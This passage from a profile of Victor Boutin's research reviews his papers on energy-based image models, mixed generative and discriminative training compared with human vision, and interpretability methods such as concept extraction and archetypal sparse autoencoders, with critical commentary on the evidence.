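His recent work uses *energy-based models*, which assign each possible image an energy, a number that is lower for more likely images. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2025), to which Boutin and the first author contributed equally, uses energy to find natural paths between two images. The method treats steps as longer where the energy is high, so the shortest path avoids unlikely images. A tilted letter then rotates into its new position instead of dissolving into it. For paths from cats to dogs, the team's best method scored 16.5 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 42.5 for a straight-line blend and 32.7 for the best alternative. The paths also move faster through familiar orientations. The team likens this to people getting quicker at mental rotation with practice, but did not test it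 on people.

ML Anthology's list of his conference papers, *Boutin, Victor*, also includes *Deep Sturm–Liouville* (2025), on regularization with learnable basis functions. David Vigouroux is the first author.

In a 2026 study supervised jointly by Boutin and Serre, Chang Ortega and colleagues returned to the dispute between generative and discriminative accounts of vision. The models in earlier comparisons usually differed in architecture, size or training data as well as in training goal. This team changed only the training goal.

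They could do so because an ordinary classifier can double as an energy-based model. It gives an image one score per category, and only the differences between scores affect the label. Suppose it scores a photo 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and a patch of static 1 and −3. The difference is 4 both times, so it is 98% sure of "cat" in both cases. The overall level of the scores is free to carry other information, and the team used it to define the energy of image *x* from the scores *f*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*):

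$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y \exp f_y(x)$$

The photo's energy is about −5 and the static's about −1, which makes the photo some 55 times as probable. Training then maximizes a mixture of the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D+\alpha\,c\,\mathcal{L}_G$$

𝓛<sub>*D*</sub> rewards correct labels, 𝓛<sub>*G*</sub> rewards a good model of the images, and *c* rescales 𝓛<sub>*G*</sub> so that both affect the network about equally. The team raised α from 0 (classification only) to 1 (generation only) in steps of 0.1 and compared the resulting networks with people in six ways.

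| Comparison with people | Best α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image regions that matter for recognition | 0.3 | Better than either extreme |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 | Better than the models in an earlier gloss study |
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 | Best at choosing the closer of two; just behind the best classifier at detecting small changes |
| Errors on altered photos | About 0.5–0.6 | Better than either extreme, but behind large image generators |
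| Shape or texture when they conflict | About 0.5–0.6 | The best mixed models chose shape nearly 70% of the time, people about 96% |
| How people's labels divide on ambiguous pictures | 0.8 | Closest match to the human split |

The gloss result corrects a previous study, which had found that a generative model predicted human judgments better than a classifier did, but had compared models with different architectures. With the architecture fixed, pure classification did better than pure generation, and an even mixture of the two did best.

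The evidence that some generative training helps is fairly good, since the pure classifier was not the best match to people in any of the six comparisons. The evidence against purely generative training is weaker. At α = 1 the network never learns the labels, so it is bound to do badly at naming objects. Chang Ortega and colleagues leave this extreme out of one shape analysis for that reason, but the same problem affects the tests with altered photos and ambiguous pictures. The preference for shape also rose steadily with α, and a middle value apparently came out closest to people in that comparison only because the measure of closeness included accuracy.

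Four of the six comparisons used networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. To save computation, the team trained these networks on compressed codes from an existing autoencoder. The autoencoder alone matched people less well than the mixed models, and a pure classifier trained on pixels was about as accurate as one trained on the codes. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the best α might still be different for pixels. Compression may remove fine texture, which would matter most in the test of shape against texture.

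The exact best values of α are also uncertain, because the team trained most settings only two or three times. Nine of the eleven settings lie between the extremes, so if α made no difference and each of the six winning settings were independently random, all six would still fall there about 30% of the time. The orderly trends in several tests are better evidence than the positions of the peaks. The researchers suggest that the best α is higher when a task depends more on an image's details than on its category, but they devised this explanation after seeing the results.

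Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model may also copy human errors and biases, and that resembling people does not guarantee that a model is fair, safe or robust. This warning is the closest thing to a statement on AI risk in Boutin's papers on generative models. He does not discuss AI risk or governance on his website or in his seminar abstract.

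## How did he come to explainability, and what has he contributed?

Boutin began publishing on explainability in 2023. ML Anthology lists only generative-model papers for him before that year, then two explainability papers at NeurIPS 2023, both with Thomas Fel as first author. Fel worked in Serre's group and, like Boutin, had affiliations at Brown and ANITI. They also co-wrote the drawing study on diffusion models that year, which included importance maps, so Boutin's work on generative models and explainability overlapped from the start. One of the NeurIPS papers lists a Brown e-mail address for Boutin, which suggests that the work began before he settled at CerCo.

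He joined an existing program. Fel and Serre had been publishing attribution methods since 2021, and Fel had developed a concept method called CRAFT with other colleagues.

### Concepts as atoms of a dictionary

Researchers had several ways to find concepts in a network by then, but no common basis for comparing them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods solve the same problem under different restrictions. To explain how a classifier recognizes rabbits, for example, a researcher shows it many photos of rabbits and records the activity of one layer. This gives a table *A*, with a row for each photo and a column for each neuron. The researcher then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to *A*:

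$$A \approx UV^{T}$$

Each column of *V* is a concept, and each row of *U* lists how strongly the concepts are present in one photo. The team compared three methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and averaged the results over ten categories:

| Method | Restriction | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concepts are at right angles to each other | 0.54 | 0.38 |
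| K-means | Each photo gets exactly one concept | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | No negative numbers, so concepts can only add up | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Lower values are better in both columns. To measure instability, the team extracted concepts from different subsets of the photos, paired the most similar concepts and compared their directions.

Fel and Boutin preferred NMF, the method behind CRAFT, as a compromise. It rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA, and its concepts change much less from one subset to another. K-means is the most stable, but it cannot represent a photo that contains both a dog's face and grass. PCA captures what varies, so it can miss a pattern that every photo of a category shares. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other networks. The paper also fits sparse autoencoders into the formula as a fourth method but leaves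 them out of this comparison.

### Which concepts affect the answer

A concept can help rebuild the activations without influencing the label. Many photos of St. Bernards contain grass, but the network may not need the grass to recognize the dog. Fel, Boutin and colleagues therefore added a second step, which applies attribution methods to concepts instead of pixels. They fed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and measured how the output responded to changes in a concept's score. Earlier concept methods had used only a couple of attribution methods, and the team adapted seven more.

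They also proved which of these methods work best in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. From there, the network computes a category's score *y* as a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept adds a separate amount:

$$y = b+\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$$

Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of concept *v*<sub>*i*</sub> in the photo, *w* holds the network's weights for the category, and *b* is a constant. Suppose in one photo the dog's face adds 6 to the "St. Bernard" score, the fur adds 3, the grass adds 0.5 and a sofa subtracts 2. Removing the face first, then the fur, then the grass lowers the score as fast as possible. Four of the methods (Gradient Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE) always rank concepts by these amounts. The theorem states that these four methods are optimal on the standard tests that remove or add concepts one at a time,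 and a second theorem covers a test based on random removals.

The formula also shows where older methods can go wrong. The plain gradient gives only *v*<sub>*i*</sub>·*w*, so it can rank first a concept that is barely present in the photo. CRAFT's original measure is based on variance and ignores the sign, so it would rate the sofa above the grass. The proof depends on the last step being a simple sum, so it does not carry over to earlier layers.

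The team used scores for individual photos to sort the photos in a category by the evidence the network relied on. In 90% of the lemon photos, the texture of the peel mattered most. When a pile of round yellow objects mattered most, the network was right only 40% of the time. It also mistook an orange for a lemon because of the orange's peel. The team published such maps for every ImageNet category on a website called Lens.

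### How close this is to the Marseille work

For a single image, the formula is nearly the one Boutin had used in his doctorate. Without feedback, an SDPC layer minimizes the first expression below, and concept extraction minimizes the second:

$$\frac12\lVert x-D^{T}\gamma\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \lVert a-Vu\rVert_2^2$$

| In the model of the visual cortex | In concept extraction |
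|---|---|
| Image *x* | Activations *a* of a trained network |
| Atom in *D*, shown as a receptive field | Concept in *V* |
| Activity γ of a neuron | Score *u* of a concept |

The second layer of SDPC is even closer, because it rebuilds the activity of the first layer instead of an image. But in Marseille the dictionary was itself the model of the brain, whereas here it is a tool for examining another network. SDPC does not label images, so it has no counterpart to the importance step.

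Two later papers that Boutin co-wrote acknowledge the common ancestry, and both cite a 2023 study of sparse coding in V1 that Perrinet co-wrote. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces dictionary learning back to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes concept extraction as having "originated in sparse coding".

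This does not show that Boutin brought the idea to the group. Fel's CRAFT already used NMF, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi–Henry, Fel and Franchi, 2025), which Boutin did not co-write, also connects sparse autoencoders with sparse coding. *Archetypal SAE* cites none of Boutin's Marseille papers. The 2023 paper lists him and Fel as equal contributors but does not specify who worked on which part.

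Boutin's public pages do not explain the move either. Neither his outdated website nor the 2025 CONECT abstract mentions explainability as part of his research. The page for his team at CerCo, *NeuroAI*, lists "more interpretable" AI as a goal, but the selected papers by him are about generative models. He may well have recognized a familiar problem in Fel's work, since he had spent years learning dictionaries and interpreting their atoms, but this is an inference.

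### Sparse autoencoders that change with each run

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since become the usual tool for finding concepts, partly because engineers can train them like any other network on huge collections of activations. The encoder turns an activation into concept scores, and the decoder (the dictionary) rebuilds the activation from them. A *TopK* SAE keeps only the *K* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs rebuild the activations of large vision models more accurately than variants of NMF when both use equally few concepts.

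But the same SAE can learn very different concepts each time it is trained. The team trained it four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the atoms of the resulting dictionaries to get the closest overall match, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two atoms in each pair, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For a TopK SAE on the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine was only about 0.5. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another run, where its match had a cosine of 0.58.

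An average of 0.5 cannot by itself establish that half the concepts survive and the other half are new, though the researchers read it that way as a first approximation. For example, suppose the first run finds two atoms, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

| Second run finds | Cosines | Average | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | One concept survived and the other is new |
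| (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0, 0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Both concepts shifted by 60° |

A researcher could still rely on one concept in the first case but on neither in the second. The paper also reports a maximum cosine of 0.993 for the TopK SAE, which suggests that at least one atom reappeared almost unchanged, but only the full distribution of cosines would show how many did.

### The archetypal remedy

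Boutin is fifth of ten authors on the published version of *Archetypal SAE*, which Fel led with Ekdeep Singh Lubana. Their remedy restricts where atoms can lie. A standard SAE can place an atom anywhere, even far from any real activation. An archetypal SAE makes each atom a weighted average of real activations:

$$D=WA,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1$$

This keeps every atom in the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. If the only activations were (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the atom (3, 1), but no weights could give (−1, 5). The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994.

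With more than 100 million activations, *W* would be too large to train. The team therefore condensed the data into 32,000 cluster centers, *C*. These centers are averages, so they leave out the most extreme activations. To compensate, a relaxed version (RA-SAE) lets atoms move slightly outside the hull:

$$D=WC+\Lambda,\qquad \lVert\Lambda\rVert_2^2\le\delta$$

On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 concepts, the relaxed version combined the accuracy of an SAE with the stability of NMF:

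| | TopK SAE | RA-SAE | Convex NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% | 55.5% |
| Stability (average cosine between runs) | 0.542 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Coherence (lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

The gain in stability is large, but some of it may come from the atoms resembling one another. The RA-SAE did worse than the TopK SAE on coherence, which usually measures how alike the two most similar atoms are. The RA-SAE's low *stable rank* means one direction accounts for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues see this as a sign of structure, but when many atoms point in similar directions, it is also easier to find a close match for any of them in another run.

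The starting point may also contribute to the stability. In the published pseudocode, *W* and Λ always start with the same values, so runs that share their cluster centers start from identical dictionaries. Giving each run a different random start within the hull would show how much of the stability comes from the restriction itself.

Two other tests do not depend on agreement between runs. In the first, the team made collages of four objects each and checked whether each kind of object got its own concept. On DINOv2, the RA-SAE reached 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE 81%. However, the team set the number of atoms to the exact number of object types, which nobody knows for real photos. The second test measured how closely atoms line up with the directions a classifier uses for its categories. On the network ConvNeXt, an RA-SAE with about 32,000 atoms scored 0.56, compared with 0.17 for the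 TopK SAE. With 512 atoms and the same relaxation, the RA-SAE was worse, at 0.12 compared with 0.17.

Other researchers have more basic doubts about SAEs. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), on the reliability of TopK SAEs, cites "Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis" (2025) by Leask and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues on whether SAEs beat random baselines. Neither title singles out archetypal SAEs, but a dictionary can be perfectly stable without finding canonical units or beating random baselines. Boutin's next two papers on the subject build on other kinds of SAE.

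### Concepts shared by images and text

Grégoire Dhimoïla is the first author of both papers, Boutin is the third, and Agustin Picard of DEEL is also a co-author. The first paper is about vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and captions into points in a common space and place matching pairs close together. But images and captions occupy separate regions of that space, and ordinary SAEs tend to find concepts that respond to only one or the other.

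Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. If a concept is truly shared, its average squared activation should be the same for images and text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_k^2]$$

Here *z*<sub>*k*</sub> is the score of concept *k*. Their training method goes beyond equal energy by adding a small reward when an image and its own caption get similar scores. A concept that scores 4 and 0 on two photos, and 0 and 4 on their captions, has the same energy in both media, but its scores differ within each pair. The results therefore support the training method more directly than the assumption behind it.

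In artificial data with known shared concepts, the new SAE matched the true pattern of use with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for a standard one. When the assumption did not hold, both reached about 0.82, so the reward did not create false shared concepts. The team then tested six vision-language models. Reconstruction was about as good as before, and shared concepts explained more of the match between images and captions. The paper describes a more than tenfold increase across models, but its figures show that only for the smaller CLIP model. For the other five, the increase was 1.6-fold to 4-fold.

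Removing the concepts specific to one medium nearly closed the gap between images and text. This changed the success rate of searches by at most about 0.02 in five models, but by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model. Shared concepts also improved edits, such as turning a picture of a ruby into a query for a sapphire, by keeping the query closer to real images. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that they analyzed reconstructions instead of the original points, and studied only models with separate encoders for images and text.

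The method's SAE uses *matching pursuit*, which picks the best-fitting atom, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left. The algorithm also links the method to Marseille, since Perrinet teaches it in his slides and refers to his own 2004 work on it. But Dhimoïla and colleagues credit the SAE version to a 2025 paper co-authored by Fel and Lubana, so the algorithm probably did not reach the method through Boutin.

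### Matching concepts between networks

The second paper, *A Unifying Framework*, distinguishes two ways in which two networks can have the same concepts. *Translation* means that one network's concepts can rebuild the other's activations. *Concept consistency* is stricter and requires the same numbered concept to be active in both networks for the same input. The paper calls this matching "concept alignment", where "alignment" has a different meaning than it does in human alignment or AI safety.

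In theory, under certain conditions, each property implies the other. In practice, Dhimoila and colleagues found that SAEs trained for translation scored 0.728 on translation and only 0.217 on consistency. Training for consistency gave 0.140 and 0.602. Their Coupled SAE (CoSAE) pursues both goals, and also tries to match the overall distributions of the two networks:

| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
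|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| CoSAE, 1% paired data | 0.732 | 0.795 |

A lead of 0.001 is effectively a tie, but CoSAE stands out because it matches the best rival on each measure at once, even though only one input in 100 had a known counterpart in the other network. When only one in 1,000 did, its scores fell to 0.602 and 0.544. The crosscoder's consistency dropped to zero when each network's code was computed separately, because the method normally adds the codes together.

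To check their overall alignment score, the team showed people images that strongly activated one atom and asked them to pick out the matching atom's images from another network. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for atoms with high alignment scores as for those with low ones. This supports the score as a measure of something people can see, but the researchers say the concepts themselves remain unverified.

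### Other explainability papers

Boutin is third of 12 authors on MACO (2023), the other NeurIPS paper from his first year in the field. It is about feature visualization, which means generating an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. He is third of six authors on "Saliency Strikes Back" (2024), which filters out high frequencies to improve attribution methods that use a network's internal signals. *Archetypal SAE* cites what appears to be an earlier version of "Saliency Strikes Back" without his name, so he may have joined that project late. Fel is a co-author of both papers. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Julien Colin*, Fel is also a co-author of a 2026 conference paper led by Colin that lists Boutin fourth.

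Two other papers do not involve Fel. ConSim (2025), by Antonin Poché and four colleagues, evaluates concept explanations of language-processing systems by automatically testing whether they help a user predict a system's answers. Boutin is fourth author. He reposted, but did not write, a Bluesky post about ConSim celebrating "my first PhD student's first paper". Fanny Jourdan probably wrote the post, since it names all the other authors except her.

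The most recent study is *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (Durrieu, Muller and colleagues, 2026), which lists Boutin as last author, a position that often goes to a supervisor. The team trained a network to identify whether street photos came from France, India or Japan, much as GeoGuessr players do, and it was right 87% of the time. They then cut its attribution maps into pieces that resemble objects, such as road signs and vehicles. Hiding these pieces lowered the network's accuracy more than hiding random areas of similar size, and showing only these pieces preserved more accuracy than showing only random areas. Some pieces were only fragments of objects, and the team has not yet tested whether people rely on the same clues.
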